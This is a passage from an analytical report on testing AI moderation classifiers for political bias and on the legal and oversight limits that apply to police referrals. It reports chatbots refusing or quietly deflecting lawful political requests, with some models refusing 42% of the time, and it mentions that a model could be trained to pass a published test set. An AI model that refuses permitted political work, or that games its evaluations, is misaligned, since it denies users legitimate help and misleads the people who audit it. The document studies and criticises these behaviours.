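Customers who rent a classifier often can't keep such a record. Three of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues audited did not disclose the date of their model. A customer can still run the same test set every week and look for sudden changes in the results. In a similar check, Hartmann and colleagues repeated their main experiments after a few months and got consistent results.

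### Looking for political features inside the model

Comparing versions of a model shows that it has changed, but not which words affect its scores. Testers can find this out by hiding different combinations of words in a text and measuring how much each word contributes to the score. Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method of this kind, on texts that the services had misjudged. In one collection of social media posts, "traitor" was among the five terms that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms, and "tax" was among the top five for Google's text moderation service. Both words are common in ordinary political arguments.

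The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it is slow. This part of the audit took more than a million queries, and two of the services needed two weeks of continuous requests. A word list also can't show whether a model reacts to a political position expressed without typical vocabulary.

An engineer who has the model's weights can look for that more directly:

1. Run political and non-political texts through the model and record its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score.
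2. Find a pattern in those numbers that separates the two kinds of text.
3. Remove the pattern and run the protected-speech test set again.

If false alarms fall but recall on real threats doesn't, the model was probably treating politics itself as a sign of danger. If recall falls too, the pattern also carried useful information, or removing it damaged the model more generally. Finding the pattern in step 2 isn't evidence of bias, since any capable model can recognise politics. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* used this kind of intervention to erase the concept "political" from a small Llama model, and the model's refusals dropped sharply. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment on a classifier that decides whom to report.

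When the classifier is a language model, an easier check is to ask it about the distinction it should be making. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models whether each request involved organising people. Three of the four answered every time, and they correctly classified political criticism as not organising anyone in 95.2% of cases. Yet when asked in English for help with such criticism, the four models refused 42% of the time. They could draw the distinction but didn't apply it when deciding whether to refuse, so training them to draw it again would be unlikely to help.

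### Even-handedness scores

Most tests for political bias published in 2025 and 2026 examine what chatbots write rather than whom classifiers flag. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts, with each pair asking for help from opposing political positions, and rated whether the two answers were equally thorough and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% and 96% for two newer Claude models.

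Anthropic designed the test, and one of its own models graded the answers, which is a reason to be suspicious of the ranking. The company checked part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Agreement between models doesn't prove they are right, because they may share a bias. The test also deals mainly with American politics and single exchanges, so it is weak evidence of how a model would treat a Thai user or handle a long argument.

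OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's own test, which used 500 prompts to look for five kinds of bias, including refusing a political question without good reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models* reports OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed political bias. Results on prompts chosen to provoke a model therefore can't be read as everyday error rates.

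Refusals of lawful requests seem to be falling. The Future of Free Speech tested 268 prompts on controversial but legal subjects in 2024 and found that chatbots refused more than 40% of them. When it repeated the test a year later, they refused about 25%, as FIRE reports. But a count of refusals can miss responses that avoid a request without openly refusing it. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models avoided 23% of the political requests this way, for example by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A platform can similarly reduce a post's reach without flagging it, so a test of a classifier should record everything the system does to a text.

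Guard models are closer to harm classifiers, and their false positive rates differ widely. On the 665 Taiwanese prompts in *TWGuard*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 7.0% of the harmless ones and Qwen3Guard's strict mode 3.9%, while Google's ShieldGemma and Nvidia's NemoGuard stayed below 1%. Most of Qwen3Guard's false positives were on political prompts, but calculating its false positive rate for political speech also requires the number of harmless political prompts in the test. A protected-speech test set provides that number because everything in it is political.

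### When fairness measures conflict

In the earlier example of two movements that break the rules at different rates, the classifier's false positive rate was 2% for both, but its precision was 68% for the first movement and 29% for the second.

Suppose the company decides to make precision equal. The measures are tied together by this formula, in which p is the share of posts that break the rules:

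false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

Only 1% of the second movement's posts broke the rules. To reach 68% precision on those posts while keeping recall at 80%, the company would have to cut the movement's false positive rate from 2% to about 0.38%. The classifier would then be five times as likely to flag a harmless member of the first movement as a harmless member of the second. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that an imperfect classifier can't have equal precision, recall and false positive rates for two groups whose base rates differ.

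She was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant much the same risk for both groups, which could be true even if ProPublica was right.

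Achara and Chhabra used another measure, demographic parity, which compares the share of all texts flagged in each group. It is easy to calculate because nobody has to decide which texts were harmful. For the same reason, it can't show whether a movement is flagged more often because the classifier is biased or because the movement makes more threats. A company could also satisfy it by ignoring some of one side's threats. The result also depends on the threshold for flagging a text, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective fairer by this measure and Google's other service less fair.

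The false positive rate remains the best measure for protecting dissent, but police who receive referrals have good reason to care more about precision, so a company should publish both. It should also be slow to accept that one movement has a higher base rate if the figure comes from past flags, because feedback loops can distort them.

### Objections to the tests

The sentences in a matched pair may differ in more than the swapped term. "Send them back where they came from" means something different about a visiting football team than about refugees, and scoring the two alike would be a mistake. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes swapping a term leaves the rest of the sentence's meaning unchanged, and that no term has a special relationship with its context. They therefore chose neutral terms and mostly short, explicit sentences. Political pairs are harder to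 match because a slogan may have a violent history on only one side.

Testers usually let people from both political sides reject any pair of texts they consider unequal, and publish how many pairs were rejected. This helps, although each side has an incentive to reject the pairs that would embarrass it. If the classifier still treats the two sides differently on the remaining pairs, that is a reason to read the texts, but it doesn't by itself show that the classifier is biased.

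A related complaint is that the test set reflects the politics of the people who built it, since they decide which disputes to include and where anger turns into a threat. No panel can remove this bias completely, and the results will not cover a movement that nobody thought to include. The bias matters less when comparing two versions of a classifier, since both are tested on the same texts. A set with too many left-wing posts will distort the overall error rate, but it can still show that the new version flags more of them than the old one did. Inviting opposed groups to contribute texts, and reporting the results separately for each group's texts, would expose much of the remaining bias.

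None of this will stop an owner who wants to target a movement, because that owner will skip the test or keep the result secret. A company could also train its model to pass the published half of the test set, so someone outside the company should hold the hidden half. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* asks AI companies to disclose how they test their models and calls for continuous assessment by independent experts. When a classifier is on sale, outsiders can do a good deal of testing without permission, as *Lost in Moderation* did with five million queries. But they can't query a ministry's private copy unless a law or a court gives them access.

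## Legal limits, outside review and appeal

A law can require an institution to open files that outside testers could not reach, or forbid it to keep them. The United States has had rules on political files since the 1970s, mostly for the FBI and the police, and the European Union has newer rules for online platforms and AI systems. These rules have a mixed record, and few apply when a chatbot company decides on its own to report a user.

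### COINTELPRO and the Levi guidelines

From the 1950s until April 1971, the FBI ran more than 2,000 covert operations against political groups under programmes called COINTELPRO. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005), agents monitored groups even if they didn't meet the Supreme Court's standard for advocating violence, and tried to disrupt groups and discredit people. They hid microphones in Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and tried to cut off his organisation's funding and damage his marriage.

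A Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, found in 1976 that FBI headquarters alone had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. Informants reported on almost everything a group did, criminal or not. The committee still accepted that the country needed lawful domestic intelligence. Its evidence of the benefits included the case of an FBI informant in the Ku Klux Klan who reported the 1965 murder of Viola Liuzzo, a civil rights worker, within hours and whose information helped convict three Klansmen.

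Attorney General Edward Levi issued the first guidelines for FBI domestic security investigations in April 1976. To open a full investigation, agents needed "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that a person or group was or might be involved in force or violence.

The FBI's domestic security investigations fell from 21,414 in July 1973 to 4,868 in March 1976. The inspector general's history credits the guidelines, but they did not take effect until the following month, so the scandal or preparation for the new rules must explain the fall. The guidelines may have helped keep the number low afterward, as the FBI's director said in 1978 that the bureau was "practically out of the domestic security field".

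Congress considered writing such limits into law but never did, partly because the guidelines seemed to make a law unnecessary. As a result, any later attorney general could rewrite the guidelines.

### How the guidelines loosened

Several did. The table's sources are the inspector general's history for the first two changes, *The Attorney General's Guidelines* by the privacy group EPIC for the third, and Berman's *Domestic Intelligence*, a 2011 study for the Brennan Center for Justice, for the last.

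| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1983 | A "reasonable indication" of a violent enterprise replaced the need for specific facts. A new rule barred investigations based solely on First Amendment activity. |
| 1995 | The wording stayed the same, but the FBI stopped treating it as requiring an imminent crime. |
| 2002 | Agents could search commercial databases and infiltrate groups without suspecting a crime. |
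| 2008 | Agents could use informants and unlimited physical surveillance in an "assessment", which needs no sign of wrongdoing. |

The 1995 change followed the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, and the last two followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Washington Institute, a foreign policy think tank, defended the 2008 revision as necessary for counterterrorism but warned that it would need strong leadership to work. President Obama kept the revision. Berman objects that nobody outside the government can tell how often officials find threats with these powers or how often they abuse them.

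Agents could also avoid the domestic rules by classifying a case as international terrorism, which had separate guidelines. In 1983, on the word of one informant, the FBI opened such an investigation of CISPES, an American group that opposed President Reagan's policy in Central America. Headquarters told field offices to treat each of the group's roughly 180 chapters as a subject of the investigation. The FBI closed the case in 1985 without finding evidence for the informant's claims, and later counted 31 violations of the guidelines in an internal inquiry. The public learned about the investigation only in 1988, after a legal group obtained the files through a freedom of information request.

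In two FBI cases, the correction came after the damage. In 2010 the inspector general reviewed the bureau's investigations of antiwar and environmental groups and found, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, that it had opened some on thin evidence or none and made up justifications afterwards. The memo on traditionalist Catholics, written under President Biden, had a somewhat better outcome. After it leaked, the FBI formally admonished the employees involved and tightened its approval rules, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2024).

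The current guidelines still forbid investigations based only on protected speech, and so does the memo that Attorney General Pam Bondi issued to carry out NSPM-7. Bondi (2025), in *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7*, also orders the FBI to compile a list of groups whose acts "may constitute domestic terrorism" and to update its report every 30 days. The memo gives nobody a right they could enforce in court, according to its first footnote.

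Thomas Brzozowski, who advised the Justice Department on domestic terrorism cases for ten years, argues in *The Bondi Memo's Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules* (2025) that the memo leaves the old rules in place but gets around them, because agents work on what headquarters funds and asks about. His description of lists based on "ideological indicia" is an overstatement, since the memo ties the list to acts. But he is right that a group on the list gets no notice, hearing or way to clear its name. He also points out that a later government could use the same system against militias or Christian nationalists.

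### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 is harder to change because Congress passed it. It bars federal agencies from keeping records of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, such as by speaking, worshipping or joining a protest. An agency may keep such a record if a statute or the person concerned allows it, or if the record is relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity.

The law enforcement exception could cover much of what the FBI does, and courts disagree about how long it lasts. In *J. Roderick MacArthur Foundation v. FBI* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington let the bureau keep records that had been relevant when agents collected them. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the appeals court in San Francisco required a continuing reason to keep a record. It ordered the FBI to delete a 2004 memo about the two men who ran the website Antiwar.com, because the bureau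 couldn't link the memo to any current law enforcement activity.

The law can work, but it took 15 years in that case, and only someone who knows about a record can sue over it. The law also protects only American citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out the students whose visas the State Department cancelled.

If a chatbot company sent the FBI the pensioner's message about burning down parliament, agents could keep it while they checked the threat. Once they had cleared him, they would need a new reason to keep it under the San Francisco court's rule, but might not under the Washington court's.

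### Shared police files

The federal regulation 28 CFR Part 23 covers intelligence databases that police forces share and run with certain federal funds. Police may store information about a person only if they reasonably suspect that person of a crime and the information is relevant to it (National Criminal Intelligence Resource Center, *28 CFR Part 23 Regulation*). They may not store political, religious or social views unless the information relates directly to the suspected crime (Bureau of Justice Assistance, 2015). The Bureau's brochure also says police should not automatically enter a group's members in the database unless they have determined that the group is a criminal enterprise or a front for one.

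This regulation is one of the better-written rules because it requires suspicion of a crime before anyone looks at a person's politics. It also requires police to delete misleading or outdated records and to tell every agency that received them about errors.

Police have not always followed Part 23, the federal rule on shared criminal intelligence databases. In 2005 and 2006, Maryland state police spied on peaceful opponents of the death penalty and the Iraq war, and entered activists in a shared database as suspected terrorists. A former state attorney general, Stephen Sachs, reviewed the case in 2008 and found that the police had violated the rule. The public learned of the spying only because activists sued for the records.

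A larger gap is that the federal government doesn't treat a report of suspicious activity as criminal intelligence, so police can share one without reasonable suspicion. In *Gill v. Department of Justice* (2019), a federal appeals court let that lower standard stand. The standard makes some sense, because police often can't tell whether a tip is serious until they compare it with others. But a referral from a chatbot company arrives as a tip, so it could circulate for some time before the stricter rule applies.

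### Handschu in New York

New York has a local version of these rules that an outsider has checked. In 1971 activists sued the city because police had infiltrated political groups and kept files on them. The settlement took effect in 1985. Its rules for investigating political activity are known as the Handschu guidelines, after one of the plaintiffs. After the attacks of 2001, a court let the police loosen them. Police can now open a preliminary inquiry on information that suggests only the "possibility" of an unlawful act. They need written approval, which expires after a fixed time.

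For three decades no independent third party routinely checked whether the police complied. Then the city created an inspector general for the force, whose staff read a random sample of secret case files closed between 2010 and 2015. Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD's *An Investigation of NYPD’s Compliance with Rules Governing Investigations of Political Activity* (2016) reports the results:

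- Police renewed 53.5% of the extended investigations late. The late ones ran without approval for 22 days on average.
- They renewed 57.3% of approvals for informants and undercover officers late, by 31 days on average.
- Every extension of a preliminary inquiry lacked the required written reasons for continuing.
- No request to use an informant or undercover officer explained what that person would do. Nearly all contained the same copied text, including a typing error that had survived for more than ten years.

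More than 95% of the files concerned Muslims or political activity associated with Islam. The inspector general drew no conclusion about that focus, but the figure is a reason to ask how police chose whom to investigate.

In the police's favour, the inspector general also found that every case opened with enough facts to meet the guidelines, and that officers could explain orally why they had extended particular inquiries. The ACLU, which represented Muslim plaintiffs, says its lawyers often found no valid reason for opening the cases. Both could be partly right, because meeting a threshold as low as a "possibility" is weak evidence that a case was justified. The inspector general found nothing to suggest that keeping to the deadlines would have hindered any investigation.

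Partly because of the review's findings, the judge refused in October 2016 to approve a proposed settlement that would have put a civilian lawyer on the police committee. In 2017 he accepted a stronger version, which let the civilian take concerns directly to the court.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users contest decisions by online platforms. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons, including whether it used automation. The user can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform cannot rely on software alone to decide the complaint. A user who loses, or who skips this step, can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified.

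Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in the law's first two years, and that platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30%. This shows that complaints can lead platforms to correct their decisions on a large scale. The figures don't show how often platforms are wrong overall, because people mostly contest decisions they think are mistaken, or how many of the posts were political.

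Outside bodies handled far fewer cases, just over 1,800 in the first half of 2025. Users won 52% of those that reached a conclusion, according to heise online's *50 million times right*. That figure warrants some caution because users choose which body hears their case, and a body that seldom sided with them might lose business.

The largest problem has been getting platforms to cooperate. The Sun Malaysia reports that Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin that covers six platforms, received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first ten months. Just over 3,300 fell within its scope, and it decided about 1,500. The centre complained that YouTube was denying users meaningful access to it. YouTube replied that the centre lacked adequate safeguards for users' data. This concern is fair in principle because an appeal body has to see what people wrote, but it also lets a platform delay review of its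 own decisions. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, likewise find that poor participation and information-sharing limit what these bodies can do.

An outside body's ruling in a user's favor doesn't bind the platform. These bodies mostly apply the platform's own rules, because platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on those rules rather than on the content being illegal. They can find that a platform misread its ban on extremism, but usually not that the ban is too broad.

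The DSA's data access rules are better suited to finding a broad ban or a biased classifier. Approved researchers can demand data from the largest platforms to study risks to free expression and public debate. Results so far are limited. The rules for requesting non-public data took effect only in October 2025, and that December the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

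### The AI Act's ban on predicting crime

The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality. The ban is meant to ensure that authorities judge people by what they have done.

The ban would cover a police system that scores everyone in a city for the risk of arson using their age, memberships and temperament, but not software that helps an officer assess a man who has bought petrol and photographed a guard post, because the officer is relying on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban also doesn't apply to forecasts about places or to systems that the authorities use only for national security. Software that police use for both national security and ordinary law enforcement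 must still comply.

The word "solely" is a weakness here, as it is in the American rules. A police force could add one trivial fact to a profile and claim that the ban no longer applied. The Commission's guidelines require any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful, but the American footnote has no such requirement.

Nobody knows yet how well the ban works. It has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it started only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission noted in its May 2026 *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* that countries were still choosing their enforcement authorities and had little practical experience. Police systems not covered by the ban generally count as high-risk and will need human oversight, but the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027.

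### Which rules reach a chatbot company

| Rule | Does it cover a company's own decision to report a user? |
|---|---|
| FBI guidelines | No. They apply once the FBI has the report. |
| Privacy Act | No. It limits the records of federal agencies. |
| 28 CFR Part 23 | No. It limits shared police files, and tips mostly escape it. |
| Handschu guidelines | No. They apply only to New York's police. |
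| Digital Services Act | In part. It may require reasons for a ban, but not for a referral. |
| AI Act's ban | Usually not, unless the company acts for the police or a law requires it to make the prediction. |

The US Constitution's limits on searches don't bind a private company acting on its own. The closest American law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts when certain providers may give the contents of messages to the government. Providers may volunteer the contents if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury, and the act doesn't require anyone to tell the user about such a disclosure. It is unsettled whether the act covers chatbot conversations.

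European law is similarly lopsided. Under the DSA, a service that stores users' content must promptly tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It must give users reasons for removals and suspensions, but not for these reports. The rights to complain and to seek outside dispute settlement apply only to platforms that spread content to the public, so they don't cover private chats.

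OpenAI's voluntary rules leave the same gap. The company "may" notify users with reasons when it takes action against them, and users can appeal by email, but OpenAI doesn't mention telling anyone about a police referral. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* covers cases in which the government approaches the company first. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' data and disclosed some in 62 cases. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI evidently doesn't accept every official claim of an emergency, but no outsider examines its own claims when it contacts the police.

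### Telling the person

People can't contest a flag they don't know about. Garris could sue only because the memo about him had become public, and CISPES could complain only after the FBI released its files. The simplest remedy would be for the company to notify every user it reports, but that could be dangerous. A man planning to kill his family might act sooner, destroy evidence or retaliate against the person he thinks informed on him, and he would learn which words to avoid.

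American wiretap law deals with the same danger by delaying the notice. A judge must normally have the target told within 90 days after the wiretap ends, but can postpone this for good cause. A chatbot company could adapt the idea:

1. On the day it makes a referral, the company sends a sealed copy of the messages and its reasons to an outside reviewer.
2. The reviewer checks promptly whether the case met the company's published standard. If it didn't, the company tells the police.
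3. After 90 days the company notifies the user, unless the police give the reviewer a specific reason to wait. Each extension needs a new reason and expires by itself.
4. The notice contains the messages, the category of harm, the agency that received them and instructions for an appeal.
5. If the user wins, the company sends a correction to every agency it told, as Part 23 requires of police.

In the pensioner's case, the reviewer would probably object within days, long before the pensioner heard about it. If there were a real plot, the police could delay the notice until they had made an arrest. But extensions of the delay could become as routine as New York's copied requests, so someone should publish how many the reviewer grants. Delaying the notice also makes little sense if the company banned the account immediately, since the ban would already have warned the user.

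If a chatbot responds to suicide risk by offering a crisis line, the user sees the response immediately, and the company has less reason to hide why it appeared.

The appeal should go to someone outside the team that made the referral. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Overview of the Office of Inspector General New York City Police Department* (2019), New York's police had upheld none of the 2,495 complaints of biased policing they had received since 2014. Zero is a suspicious result, even though such complaints are hard to prove. Platforms reversed about 30% of contested decisions on internal review, perhaps because restoring a post has few consequences for them, while upholding a complaint of bias means finding against a colleague. A company that has sent the police to someone's door has more to lose by admitting a mistake than one that has deleted a post.

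### Outside auditors

Auditors can look for patterns across many cases, not just the one under appeal. New York's inspector general found a pattern because the office chose a random sample and read the actual files. In 1990, the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that FBI agents had monitored First Amendment activity in about 11.5% of the international terrorism cases it studied. But the FBI didn't give it full access to the case files, so it couldn't tell whether agents had violated anyone's rights.

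Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it isn't yet clear whether the auditors will examine police referrals or how classifiers treat political speech.

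A useful audit would cover a random sample of referrals, dismissed cases and policy changes. The auditor should be able to publish the findings without the company's approval, and the company shouldn't be able to replace an auditor for a critical report. The government that arranged these commitments also penalised Anthropic in a dispute over limits on surveillance, so an auditor who reported only to that government would be a poor check on its political pressure. Canada's Bill C-34 would send companies' referral figures to a regulator, an arrangement with the same weakness if the regulator isn't independent.

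### Staff who object

Employees often see misuse before any auditor does. Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026) presents the account of a former FBI intelligence supervisor in Los Angeles. Fields alleges that a senior Justice Department official and the White House pressed the FBI in 2025 to investigate people protesting against immigration enforcement, solely because of their protected speech. She says she objected internally, citing the rule against such investigations, and then suffered reprisals that forced her out. She sent these allegations to two senators in October 2026, and they give only one side. If the allegations are true, the rule failed to protect protesters when the order came from senior officials.

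FBI staff have legal protection for reporting wrongdoing, but that protection has weaknesses. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's notice *DOJ OIG Releases Management Advisory Memorandum* points to inconsistencies between the bureau's policy against retaliation and the code it uses to discipline people who retaliate.

Employees of AI companies have narrower protection for this kind of complaint. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks, which the law defines as harm to more than 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. A company reporting one protester to the police wouldn't meet that definition. Other laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but flagging lawful dissent may be legal. A company could close this gap by promising in a contract not to punish anyone for refusing to apply a political category or for telling the outside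 auditor about one, and by letting an arbitrator decide disputes.

Reviewers handle private messages and evidence about possible attacks, so a company can't let each of them decide what to publish. A protected channel to an auditor or regulator would address most of that concern.

### The overseers themselves

Many of these safeguards depend on officials a president can remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general from other departments. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but didn't reinstate the officials who had sued. Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, leaving the board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, without enough members to take formal decisions. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security cut nearly all the staff of its civil rights office,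 which it said had obstructed immigration enforcement. An elected government is entitled to reorganise departments, but fewer people now check whether agents obey the rules.

Secrecy also limits the remaining overseers. Eddington (2026), in *The FBI Built Secret AI "Election" Investigation Rules*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that the FBI has blacked out what triggers an investigation under its rules on AI and elections. He accepts that the bureau may have good answers and wants Congress to compel it to give them. Without knowing the triggers, the public can't judge whether a false rumour about polling stations is enough to start an investigation.

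### Four questions to compare the designs

| | FBI | New York police since 2017 | DSA outside bodies | OpenAI's referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the definition? | The attorney general | A court-approved settlement | Mostly the platform | OpenAI |
| Who can inspect it? | Anyone, for the published parts; the inspector general and Congress for some of the rest | Anyone, for the rules; the inspector general and the civilian member for cases | Anyone, for the published rules; the outside body for a case, if the platform cooperates | Anyone, for the broad criteria; only OpenAI for cases |
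| Who can reverse a flag? | The FBI, or a court if the person finds out | The police, or a court | The platform | OpenAI can lift a ban, but cannot recall a referral |
| What does a reviewer lose by disagreeing? | Possibly a career | Little for the civilian member, though the mayor appoints that person | Little | Possibly a job |

New York's design does best on the four questions, mainly because no single official controls the answers to all of them. Its rules are weak and the police often broke them, but an outsider could count the violations and a judge could act on the count. The European bodies have independent reviewers but can't enforce their rulings, much as the World Psychiatric Association could force out the Soviet society but couldn't release a patient. The FBI has detailed rules, but the official who can rewrite them also oversees the agents who apply them.

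A company could copy the better parts without waiting for a law. It could have an outside panel approve each change to the definition of a reportable threat, and pay the panel's members a fixed fee for a term it can't cut short. This would cost money and sometimes delay a change the company needs after an attack. To limit the delay, an emergency rule could take effect at once and lapse after 30 days unless the panel approved it. But a company can cancel a voluntary promise, so the panel would stay independent only as long as the owners wanted, unless a contract or statute made the arrangement binding.
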